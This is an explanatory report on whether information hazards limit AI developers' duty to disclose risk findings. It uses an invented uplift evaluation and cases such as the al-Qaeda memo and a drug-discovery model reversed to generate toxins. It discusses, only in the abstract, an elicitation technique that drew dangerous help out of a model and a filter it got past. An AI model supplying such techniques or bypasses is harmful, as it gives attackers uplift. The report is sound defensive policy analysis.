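# Information hazards as a limit on the duty to disclose AI risk findings

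## What an information hazard is and how it could limit a duty to disclose

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its examples range from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to the ending of a film. Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence produces hazards of the more serious kind, because AI developers and outside testers learn how a system could contribute to serious harm. In this report, a *risk finding* is a piece of such knowledge, which may be a test result, an incident or a weakness in a safeguard. Whoever holds a risk finding has a moral duty to tell others about the risk, the *duty to disclose*, whether or not the law also requires it. But some risk findings would help people who want to cause the harm, so a developer that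 publishes one may give them the means to do it.

### An invented laboratory finding

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person carry out a dangerous laboratory task. It recruits novices and divides them into two groups. One group works with the internet and textbooks, the other with the same resources plus the model. In the first group 10% succeed, in the second 30%. This is a *dangerous capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. The difference between the groups measures the model's *uplift*: how much more a person can achieve with the model than with what was already available. (Published information can give uplift too, which is where the trouble starts.)

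The developer now has six things it could tell people, and it is easy to run them together:

1. The bare conclusion: the model gives novices real help with this task.
2. The size of the effect: success rises from 10% to 30%.
3. The test design: what the novices had to do, what counted as success, how much time they had.
4. The technique: a way of instructing the model that drew far better help out of it than ordinary questions did.
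5. The transcripts: the complete exchanges between the novices and the model, including those of the people who succeeded.
6. The failed safeguard: a filter that should have blocked these exchanges, and the reason why it let them through.

The *conclusion* of the finding, in the wider sense, is what the risk is and how large it is, which covers both the bare conclusion and the size of the effect. The *method* is the test design, the technique and the transcripts. The failed safeguard belongs partly to each, because the fact that the filter failed is relevant to the size of the risk, while an explanation of how it failed comes close to instructions for getting past it.

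Many people could use some of this information. A regulator deciding whether the model may stay on the market would want most of the list. A rival developer with a similar filter urgently needs the sixth item, and people who live where an attack might happen have an interest in at least the first. None of them can easily find it out alone. The developer has the model before anyone else, decides which outsiders may test it, and keeps the logs. An outside evaluator may know one test just as well but is often bound by confidentiality terms. Someone who wants to perform the task for bad reasons would look first at the technique and the transcripts.

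### What the definition covers

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so in that respect it is narrower than the everyday idea of "dangerous information." If the 30% came from a scoring error, publishing it could still do damage, but his definition would exclude that harm because the figure would be false. He also counts the *potential* spread of information as a source of risk. The transcripts are therefore hazardous even if the developer never publishes them, because someone could steal or leak them from its server.

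An information hazard is only a risk of harm. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The post proposes a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but there might be some. It warns against applying the stronger label to a whole field such as biology. This distinction is useful for the laboratory finding, because one can say who would misuse the transcripts and how, but doing the same for the bare conclusion takes more argument. It may still be possible, since Bostrom's catalogue of hazards includes general ideas and simply drawing attention to something, as well as detailed data.

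Calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it, because the term doesn't specify how serious the harm would be or who would suffer it. Bostrom catalogues such harms but declines to weigh them against the benefits of information. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to act as if the hazard did not exist, and that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so. His definition also covers a firm's loss of trade secrets to a competitor, so a developer could truthfully call its finding an information hazard and mean only that publication would cost it money.

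### Three readings of "limit"

Saying that a hazard *limits* the duty to disclose could mean that it cancels the duty, so that the developer owes nobody the hazardous part. It could also mean that the hazard outweighs the duty, but the duty still exists. Or the duty could keep its full strength, and the hazard could change only how the developer must meet it. Which of these is right can affect what a developer who withholds the material must still do.

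#### Cancelling the duty

Duties sometimes lapse. *William David Ross* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher W. A. Pickard-Cambridge. Chuck promises to put a new string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, but before then Peter contracts an illness that will prevent him from ever using the violin again. Chuck seems clearly no longer bound by his promise, and presumably he has nothing to make up for either.

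Some philosophers have described conflicts between duties similarly. The eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price wrote that a considerable public benefit may set aside every obligation that competes with it; Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, notes that Price elsewhere speaks of duties as "cancelled". Alan Donagan reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, he held that moral rules are absolute and that apparent exceptions are tacit conditions within the rules. On that model, the rule is something like "disclose risks unless doing so would arm an attacker", and a developer that keeps the whole laboratory finding to itself has broken no rule and has nothing to explain.

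For the finding as a whole this is hard to believe. Chuck's promise lapses because its point has gone. The point of telling people about the laboratory finding has not gone anywhere: the model still triples a novice's chances, and the people whom an attack could reach are no safer for being ignorant of it. Cancellation is more plausible for particular layers. A resident of the city never had much use for the transcripts, and it would be odd to say that the developer owed them to her until the hazard intervened. (Strictly, that duty never arose in the first place, but the practical upshot is the same.)

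#### Outweighing the duty

The standard account of an outweighed duty comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930), by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross found both Kant's and G. E. Moore's theories of duty too simple. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exceptions, and Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good. Ross gives the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thinks the man should break it, contrary to Kant, but that not every gain would justify doing so, contrary to Moore. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, Ross thinks most people would still keep the promise, and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking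 it.

In such a case, the promise creates a *prima facie duty*. An act is a prima facie duty when some feature of it, such as keeping a promise, would make it one's actual duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the Latin, which suggests a duty that only appears to exist at first sight. He meant a real feature of the situation that still counts when another consideration outweighs it. The man who breaks his appointment rightly feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and he has a duty "to make up somehow" to his friend. According to Skelton, this is where Ross differs from Price, whose work does not clearly state that such a duty remains.

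The developer has a prima facie duty to disclose the finding and a prima facie duty not to injure others, which Ross regarded as more stringent than the duty to do good. Publishing the transcripts would not itself injure anyone, since a criminal would have to act on them, and it is debatable how far the stricter duty covers unintentional help to criminals. If the duty to disclose is anything like a promise, the hazard must outweigh it by a good margin, so a slight or fanciful hazard would not be enough. Even if the hazard seems great enough, the developer cannot be certain that it has judged correctly. Ross calls any such verdict a "considered opinion (it is never more)" and says that whoever acts on it takes a moral risk.

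After withholding the technique and the transcripts, the developer still has obligations, including later disclosure. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one can return it later, when the friend is no longer a threat. Similarly, if the laboratory finding becomes harmless because the developer has repaired the model or because better defences exist, the original duty to disclose applies again.

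A developer that withholds a finding also owes an explanation. The American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that overridden rights "leave a trace", and he thought that failing to give amends or an explanation afterwards is a further wrong. His example is a guest who misses dinner because he stopped to help an accident victim, and must telephone his hostess as soon as he can. The developer's equivalent would be to announce that it is withholding something and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the hazardous information.

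In *The Traces Left Behind*, Da Silva proposes three conditions that an outweighed duty must meet to leave such a trace. The duty must rest on more than the good that fulfilling it would do. It must be owed to a foreseeable class of people who hold a corresponding right. And what is wrong with the act that goes against the duty must not be negligible compared with what is right with it. In one of Da Silva's cases, a traveller keeps a lunch appointment instead of stopping to help build a parade float that would have given pleasure to many. He owes the builders no explanation, because his only reason to help was the good it would have done.

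The first of these conditions matters greatly for AI developers, because what a developer owes after withholding a finding depends on the *ground* of its duty, the reason it owes disclosure at all. If the duty to disclose the laboratory finding rests solely on the good that disclosure would do, no trace remains once the hazard outweighs that good, and the developer may keep quiet without explaining itself, much as if the hazard had cancelled the duty. A trace does remain if the people exposed have a right to know about dangers that others impose on them, or if the developer promised to publish its test results. The requirement of a foreseeable class is easier to satisfy. Nobody can name the people whom an attack would kill, but Da Silva allows the right to belong to a large group whose members are hard to identify. The argument shows only where traces would be if there were any, and its evidence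 consists largely of reactions to small imaginary cases.

On a more deflationary view, making amends afterwards may be only a matter of decency. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda and afterwards encourages Belinda and offers her tips. The coach has violated no duty, not even an outweighed one, and is just being decent. Perhaps the same is true of a developer that explains its silence, in which case one that explains nothing is being rude but hardly commits a second wrong. It may not matter much which view is right about a missed dinner, but the people around the developer's model remain in danger while they wait, and this seems to call for more than courtesy. They need protection in place of the warning, such as a working filter or a limit on who may use the model. That obligation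 does not depend on traces, because the developer's own product raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, and a duty not to injure others is reason enough to bring it down again.

#### Changing the form of the duty

In Plato's example, the friend who wants his weapon back is himself the danger, whereas most people with a claim to the laboratory finding are harmless and the danger comes from a few others in the same audience. The developer can therefore often separate the two groups, by publishing only some layers of the finding or by giving the sensitive layers only to certain recipients. If the hazard affects only the form of the duty, a developer that does this well has met its duty in full and has nothing to make up for.

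Bostrom says that one response to an information hazard is to choose an appropriate format and context for the information. He was thinking of information that distracts or biases its readers, where a better format can help the same people a worse one would harm. This is harder when the danger is that an attacker will use the information, because a version of the finding that is useless to the attacker may also be less useful to a regulator.

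Whether the developer has met its duty depends on what the duty requires, and a duty can be defined so modestly that any press release would satisfy it. The dispute about the violin string also depended on how a duty was interpreted. Ross replied that both men had tacitly assumed the promise would lapse if Peter could never play again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his opponents could offer the same interpretation and explain it by the lack of any good in fitting the string. An interpretation of a duty needs a reason, and for disclosure the natural reason is what the recipient needs the information for. If the developer publishes only the conclusion and the two percentages, a resident deciding whether to press for stricter rules may have enough. A regulator who has to judge the quality of the study does not, because the same percentages could come from two groups of ten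 people, with one success in one group and three in the other, or from two groups of a thousand. For the regulator, the short version is a partial breach, and if a hazard justifies it, it does so by outweighing the need for the missing information.

All three readings can therefore apply to a single finding. The developer may never have owed the public its transcripts. It may meet its duty to the regulator by sharing the test design in confidence. It may have to keep the details of the failed filter from the public for now, while telling other developers who use a similar filter. Once all the developers have repaired their filters, the reason for secrecy is gone, and on Ross's account the developer still has its original duty to disclose.

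## How a published risk finding can help someone cause harm

An attacker who obtains the transcripts from the invented laboratory study has something close to instructions. Knowing only that the model helps novices is much less useful, though it may still help. Bostrom describes such differences by distinguishing six *modes* in which information passes from one person to another, each with its own kind of risk.

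### Six modes of transfer

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Among AI findings, the transcripts and the exact wording of the technique are data hazards. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. Once somebody has shown that a nuclear bomb works, others are more likely to succeed in building one. The transcripts would mostly help a novice, who could not have supplied the details, whereas an expert can do a lot with one sentence about the technique.

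An *attention hazard* arises when someone merely points to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. A *template hazard* comes from something others can imitate, such as a firm's way of organising its work or a bad role model. A successful novice's transcript contains a template even if none of the answers in it were secret, because it shows how the novice divided up the task and what they did when they got stuck. The test design may also be a template, since it lays out what a person has to do and what counts as success.

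A *signaling hazard* comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is the academic who avoids a topic popular with crackpots for fear of looking like one. A developer that reports a large uplift reveals how capable its model is. It may also look more reckless than a rival that never ran the test, which gives developers a reason not to run tests. Lastly, an *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid account can trigger mental processes that a dry one does not, so a magazine story about the novice who succeeded might excite someone who would not react to the 30% figure.

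The table applies the six modes to the six layers of the invented finding. Its entries are judgements, and another finding would need different ones.

| Layer | Data | Idea | Attention | Template | Signaling | Evocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | none | some | high | none | some | some |
| Size of the effect | none | some | high | none | high | none |
| Test design | some | some | high | high | some | none |
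| Technique | high | high | some | some | none | none |
| Transcripts | high | high | some | high | some | high |
| Failed safeguard | high | high | high | none | high | none |

The developer can remove nearly all of the data hazard and the worst of the idea hazard by withholding the technique, the transcripts and the details of the failed safeguard. The attention hazard is harder to remove, because every layer of the finding carries some of it and even the bare conclusion carries a lot.

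### How a bare conclusion narrows the search

Bostrom points out that an adversary must search among the many ways of doing harm for one that suits his purpose. Suppose an attacker is considering twenty approaches, only one of which works, and needs a month to try each. If he tries them in random order, he will find the right one after ten and a half months on average. If a published conclusion lets him cut the list to four, the average falls to two and a half months, even though the conclusion doesn't explain how to carry out any of them.

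Reassuring results can also help an attacker. If a developer reports that its model gives no uplift on sixteen of twenty tasks, an attacker can focus on the other four. More generally, the better defenders become at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. This is a problem for evaluators, whose job is to find out which dangers are real.

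The arithmetic assumes that the attacker would otherwise have searched blindly and that he believes the announcement. How much the announcement helps him also depends on how specific its conclusion is. A statement that some AI models can help novices with dangerous biology adds little for anyone who follows the subject, while one that names the model and the task narrows the search a great deal. Bostrom rightly warns that discussing an already public idea can do further harm by making it more salient, but the hundredth article presumably adds less salience than the first. The announcement also alerts defenders, so whether it does net harm is a separate question.

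### The al-Qaeda memo

There is some evidence that attackers take hints of this kind. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent a memo to Muhammad Atif, the head of its Military Committee. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons, and he wrote that his side had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them.

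The memo first became public through the *Wall Street Journal*. Its reporter Alan Cullison had bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed had come from Atif's office, and he and Andrew Higgins described the files on 31 December 2001. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the *Journal* paid a looter $1,100 for a desktop machine and said US officials had confirmed that its files were authentic. WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) broadcast the sentence about the enemy within the week. Cullison published a longer extract in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 2004, which Pita and Gunaratna (2009) quote in *Revisiting Al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program*.

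The memo is therefore probably genuine, but al-Zawahiri's account of how the interest began is doubtful. Pita and Gunaratna note that the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought the group's interest began with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. So Western warnings can hardly have introduced the whole organisation to such weapons, though they may have introduced al-Zawahiri to them, or shifted a general interest towards biological weapons.

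It is also unclear whose warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. Peter Klein, a television producer, told WNYC that the enemy in the memo was him and every other reporter who covered bioterrorism.

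Al-Qaeda did act on this interest. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, recounts that US forces found writings on biological and chemical warfare in the group's compounds, along with laboratories. But the anthrax programme that followed the memo began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist could not obtain what he needed. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000, and the invasion of Afghanistan forced his successor out of the laboratory the next year. A warning may have prompted the programme, but the programme produced no weapon.

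The warnings may also have been wrong. Pita and Gunaratna stress how difficult these weapons are to produce, even for states, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax despite having plenty of money. If the repeated warning was that anyone could make them, it was false, and Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information, does not strictly apply. This makes the memo weaker as evidence about information hazards but more worrying as a precedent for AI. A developer that announces uplift for novices is saying that something difficult has become easier, which is the kind of claim that drew al-Zawahiri's attention. If the developer is right, anyone who acts on the announcement should do better than al-Qaeda did.

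### Toxic molecules on a computer

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and three colleagues took a model for designing medicines, which normally avoids toxic molecules, and reversed it to generate them. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that met the threshold they had set. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic. They ran the experiment for a Swiss conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons, and by their own account had given little thought to misuse before the invitation. They chose to publish the result to alert others in their field, but left out the details a reader would need to repeat it.

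The figure of 40,000 is easy to overinterpret because it counts predictions. The researchers made none of the molecules, and some of the predictions may be wrong. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to produce the substance and deliver it, and known agents are lethal enough that a longer list might not help much. One could also object to publishing at all. The researchers withheld the data, but an expert may need only the idea of reversing the model's purpose, which fits into one sentence. This objection is weaker because the idea was not hard to think of, and there is a reason to publish, since colleagues who had never considered misuse, as the researchers themselves had not, could hardly guard against it.

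### Dangers to the public and losses to the firm

Bostrom classifies information hazards by their effects as well as by how the information travels. An *enemy hazard* exists when an enemy, or a potential one, obtains information that makes it stronger and therefore a greater threat.

A *competitiveness hazard* is the risk that a competitor, who need not be an enemy, will get ahead by learning something, as when a rival applicant knows more and gets the job. Bostrom treats the *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that one firm will obtain another's valuable knowledge, as a special case. He also lists an *embarrassment hazard*, which includes damage to a firm's reputation.

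A single disclosure can create several kinds of risk. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider what developers should tell others about the models they use for their own research. Details of safeguards could help adversaries evade them. Describing how the developer uses its models could reveal its workflow to competitors, and admitting that the models run with little human oversight could attract regulators. Only the risk from adversaries endangers the public. The other two harm the developer, and attention from regulators may benefit everyone else.

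The firm's losses may belong in a moral case for withholding a finding. Its employees and investors have interests that matter too, and it may have promised its partners confidentiality. Bostrom adds that threats to intellectual property can discourage research in a whole industry. If only conscientious developers disclose, they may lose ground to those that don't, which would be bad for others as well as their shareholders.

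Even so, these losses are not hazards that could limit the duty to disclose a danger. The duty exists because the developer's product exposes other people to risk, and the cost of telling them is part of the cost of making such a product. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes cannot keep quiet on the grounds that a recall would be expensive or that its rivals would learn something about its brakes. The expense might entitle it to choose the cheaper of two warnings, but only if both are equally effective.

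The two kinds of reason can be told apart by whom the developer should inform. If it fears that attackers will exploit the failed safeguard, a rival with a similar filter should be among the first it tells, in confidence, whereas if it fears for its trade secrets, that rival should be the last. A developer that cites an information hazard as its reason for not warning rivals is therefore probably protecting its commercial interests rather than the public. The exception is a rival that would use the information to do something dangerous. The developer can then weigh that danger to the public without counting its own lost profits.

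### The race hazard

A competitor that wishes no one harm may still become dangerous if it learns something that leads it to take less care. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, formally model this possibility as a race between two states to build a powerful technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety.

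The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and its advantage depends on the *decisiveness* of the race. When decisiveness is low, a weak state can win by luck, while at very high values the slightest lead decides the race. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that it does so without causing a disaster that affects both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the *enmity* between the states if its rival wins and avoids disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, a rival's success is worth only 0.1, which is nearly as bad as a disaster.

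Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information scenarios:

- With *no information*, neither state knows even its own capability, and both choose the same level of safety.
- With *private information*, each knows only its own. Strong states choose more safety because they can afford it, and the danger comes from weak states that cut corners and win.
- With *public information*, each knows both capabilities, and its choice depends on the gap between them.

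In the simplest version of the public scenario, the slightest lead decides the race, and the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 can be perfectly safe and still win. A lead of 0.45 reduces its safety to 0.5, an even chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 reduces it to 0.1, a 90% chance of disaster. Public knowledge can therefore make a race much more dangerous when the rivals are close in capability, though it can make the race safer when one is far ahead.

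Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness. In one set of simulations, again with an enmity of 0.9, public information was riskier than private information above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which assumed that the better performer always wins, had found public information more dangerous where enmity was high. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the newer analysis, calls this "the information hazard result" and finds that it holds only under high decisiveness. Having no information was never riskier than having private information, because states that do not know where they stand have little reason to take risks.

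Historical examples suggest that revealing a capability can either speed up a race or help prevent one. After the Soviet Union launched a satellite in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own into orbit four months later. In the same period, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them. The Americans believed they were behind and built rapidly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its real capability. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot also be used to test it.

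Suppose the developer publishes the rise from 10% to 30%. This discloses a danger, but it also gives rivals a small clue to how capable the model is, and a rival that discovers it is slightly behind may skimp on its own testing. Competitors can learn much more from using a released model, so the hazard is most serious for findings about models the developer has not released. Charnock and colleagues warn, for example, that news of a large shift of computing power to internal use could push competitors to speed up. For information that might contribute to a race, they recommend non-public reports to regulators, or sharing with outside parties under confidentiality agreements.

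Secrecy can also intensify a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, so under some conditions each will hold back as long as the other does. This restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses its level of safety only once, so its restraint cannot depend on watching the other side. AI developers release models repeatedly and can react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to their situation on this point.

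There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. But these findings were exploratory, made after the data had failed to support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment gives some reason to think that news of a rival's lead or recklessness affects how careful people are, but it gives no reason to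 prefer secrecy, because it did not compare players who could see their opponent's progress with players who could not.

### Suppression that attracts attention

Withholding a finding can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion of an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable and pursue it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

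Some ways of withholding information reveal more than others. If a developer publishes its results for nineteen dangerous tasks and blacks out the twentieth, it shows attackers which task to focus on. If it posts a technique and deletes it a week later, anyone with a saved copy can tell which passage the developer thought was dangerous. The developer would reveal less by deciding before testing which kinds of detail it will never publish, then omitting them from every report, including reports on tasks where the model turned out to be no help.

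## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

Almost any risk finding could help some attacker a little. Whether that justifies withholding it depends on how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

### The comparison as a formula

Judged by safety alone, publishing a finding does more harm than good if

(P₁ − P₀) × H > B

Here P₁ is the chance of a successful attack within some period, such as the next year, if the developer publishes the finding, and P₀ is the chance if it does not. Both are conditional on defenders carrying on as before. H is the harm a successful attack would do. B is the harm that defenders, regulators and the public can prevent by responding to the published finding, including harm from attacks that would have happened even without publication.

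Suppose the developer in the invented laboratory study puts the chance of an attack at 1.0% if it keeps its technique secret and 1.2% if it publishes it, and expects an attack to kill 10,000 people. Publishing then adds 20 expected deaths (0.2% of 10,000). But other developers who know the technique can block it in their own models. If this would stop a quarter of all attacks, it prevents 30 expected deaths (a quarter of 1.2% of 10,000), so publishing leads to 10 fewer expected deaths than secrecy. Telling only the other developers, in confidence, is better still, because it prevents 25 expected deaths (a quarter of 1.0% of 10,000) and adds none if nobody leaks the technique.

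Nobody can estimate such chances to a tenth of a percentage point, but the formula shows that only the difference between P₁ and P₀ matters on the attacker's side. Publishing a complete recipe for a weapon adds almost nothing to the danger if every library already has it, apart from the attention it draws. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) therefore rate information as high-risk only if it adds a significant capacity for harm to what is already widely available.

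They also compare hazardous information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less dangerous when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. Suppose an attack requires the novice's laboratory task and four others. If he has a 10% chance at each of the others, raising his chance at the first from 10% to 30% raises his chance of completing all five from 0.001% to 0.003%. If he has a 90% chance at each of the others, the same improvement raises his chance of completing all five from 6.6% to 19.7%. His chances triple either way, but the second increase is more than 6,000 times as large as the first, so a developer that reports only the ratio says little about the size of the hazard.

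B depends on whether anybody can act on the news. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, list what early notice of a dangerous capability makes possible. Governments can evaluate its impact and secure what is vulnerable, AI companies can reduce the immediate risk, and the firms that supply computing power can tighten security and check that their customers comply with the rules. If none of this is possible, B is close to zero however alarming the finding. (B also leaves out any right that people have to know about a danger, since the formula covers only safety.)

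### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

Computer security experts often say that there is "no security through obscurity", but a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to work out when each is right. His model sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
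|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The two effects conflict strongly only in the information-sharing case, and the most useful risk findings, such as the details of the failed safeguard, tend to fall into that case.

Swire explains why soldiers and programmers disagree by considering how much attackers can learn by trying. His example in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), is a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but his friends will walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. It works badly for firewalls and mass-market software, which hackers can probe as often as they like with little effort. Hidden cameras are an exception, because an intruder can walk past one many times without learning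 that it is there.

Both situations arise with AI. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot's filter repeatedly, so hiding how the filter works probably gains the developer little time. Hiding how the developer spots suspicious accounts may gain more, for the same reason as with the camera. Without the transcripts from the laboratory study, an attacker has to learn from failed experiments, each of which may take weeks. Publishing the transcripts would spare him those experiments. How much attackers learn is hard to estimate, though, as Swire agreed in a comment on the blog of the security specialist Adam Shostack.

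Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous, when nobody can warn them without also warning attackers, and when nobody can order them to improve their defences. An army, by contrast, can recognise its own members and give them orders. A few large AI developers could likewise be warned in private, but the many people who run copies of a freely downloadable model could not.

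Even in computer security, openness can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. The company called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics replied with arguments from the same field, saying that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat.

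Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that both sides were relying on an analogy with software flaws that may not hold. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

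Other weaknesses have no such remedy. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so knowing how to make a virus may not help anyone protect people from it. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone design a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many of the weaknesses that AI exploits to be social, because AI automates things that only people used to do. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The vulnerability was the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls and would sometimes raise false alarms.

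In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone." The range is lower for computer code than for a new insight. Similarly, the transcripts mostly help novices, while the idea behind the technique helps experts.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on a comparison of fields, not a count of attacks. Risk findings also differ from the research they had in mind, because a single finding can reveal both a failed filter and a dangerous laboratory technique. If the filter runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can replace it for every user at once, much like fixing a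 software flaw. But nobody can quickly fix people's physical vulnerability to the laboratory technique.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Lewis and colleagues about what the comparison should leave out. Researchers often say that a paper does little harm because another group would soon have published the same thing, or because it adds only a little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They are right about future papers, because if ten groups each publish on the grounds that the other nine would have, that excuse is true only because all ten act on it. But no decision can withdraw the existing literature, so Lewis and colleagues' rule seems better there. A long series of papers that each add a little can still amount to a recipe, so a developer should add up its own disclosures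 before calling the latest one harmless.

### Lessons from biology

Lewis and colleagues add that the danger depends on what kind of attacker one expects. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easily discovered facts already, and sharing those facts will mostly help defenders. But most attackers may be unable to make even an easy discovery on their own if they are many and unskilled. Uplift studies usually concern novices, so the fact that an expert could quickly work out a finding is a poor argument for publishing it.

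The size of the potential harm, H, can decide whether a finding should be disclosed. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox, a related virus. The paper also prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless think disclosure may need stronger justification in this case, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

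They take a different view of a botulinum toxin that researchers announced in 2013. The discoverers withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. The worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and the secrecy limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it looked.

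### What others may find on their own

P₀ is seldom zero, because someone else may discover what the developer withholds. Suppose a developer keeps quiet about a weakness that many safeguards share, and each month there is a 5% chance that someone else finds it. The chance that nobody finds it within six months is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the chance of rediscovery is about 26%. Over a year, it rises to about 46%.

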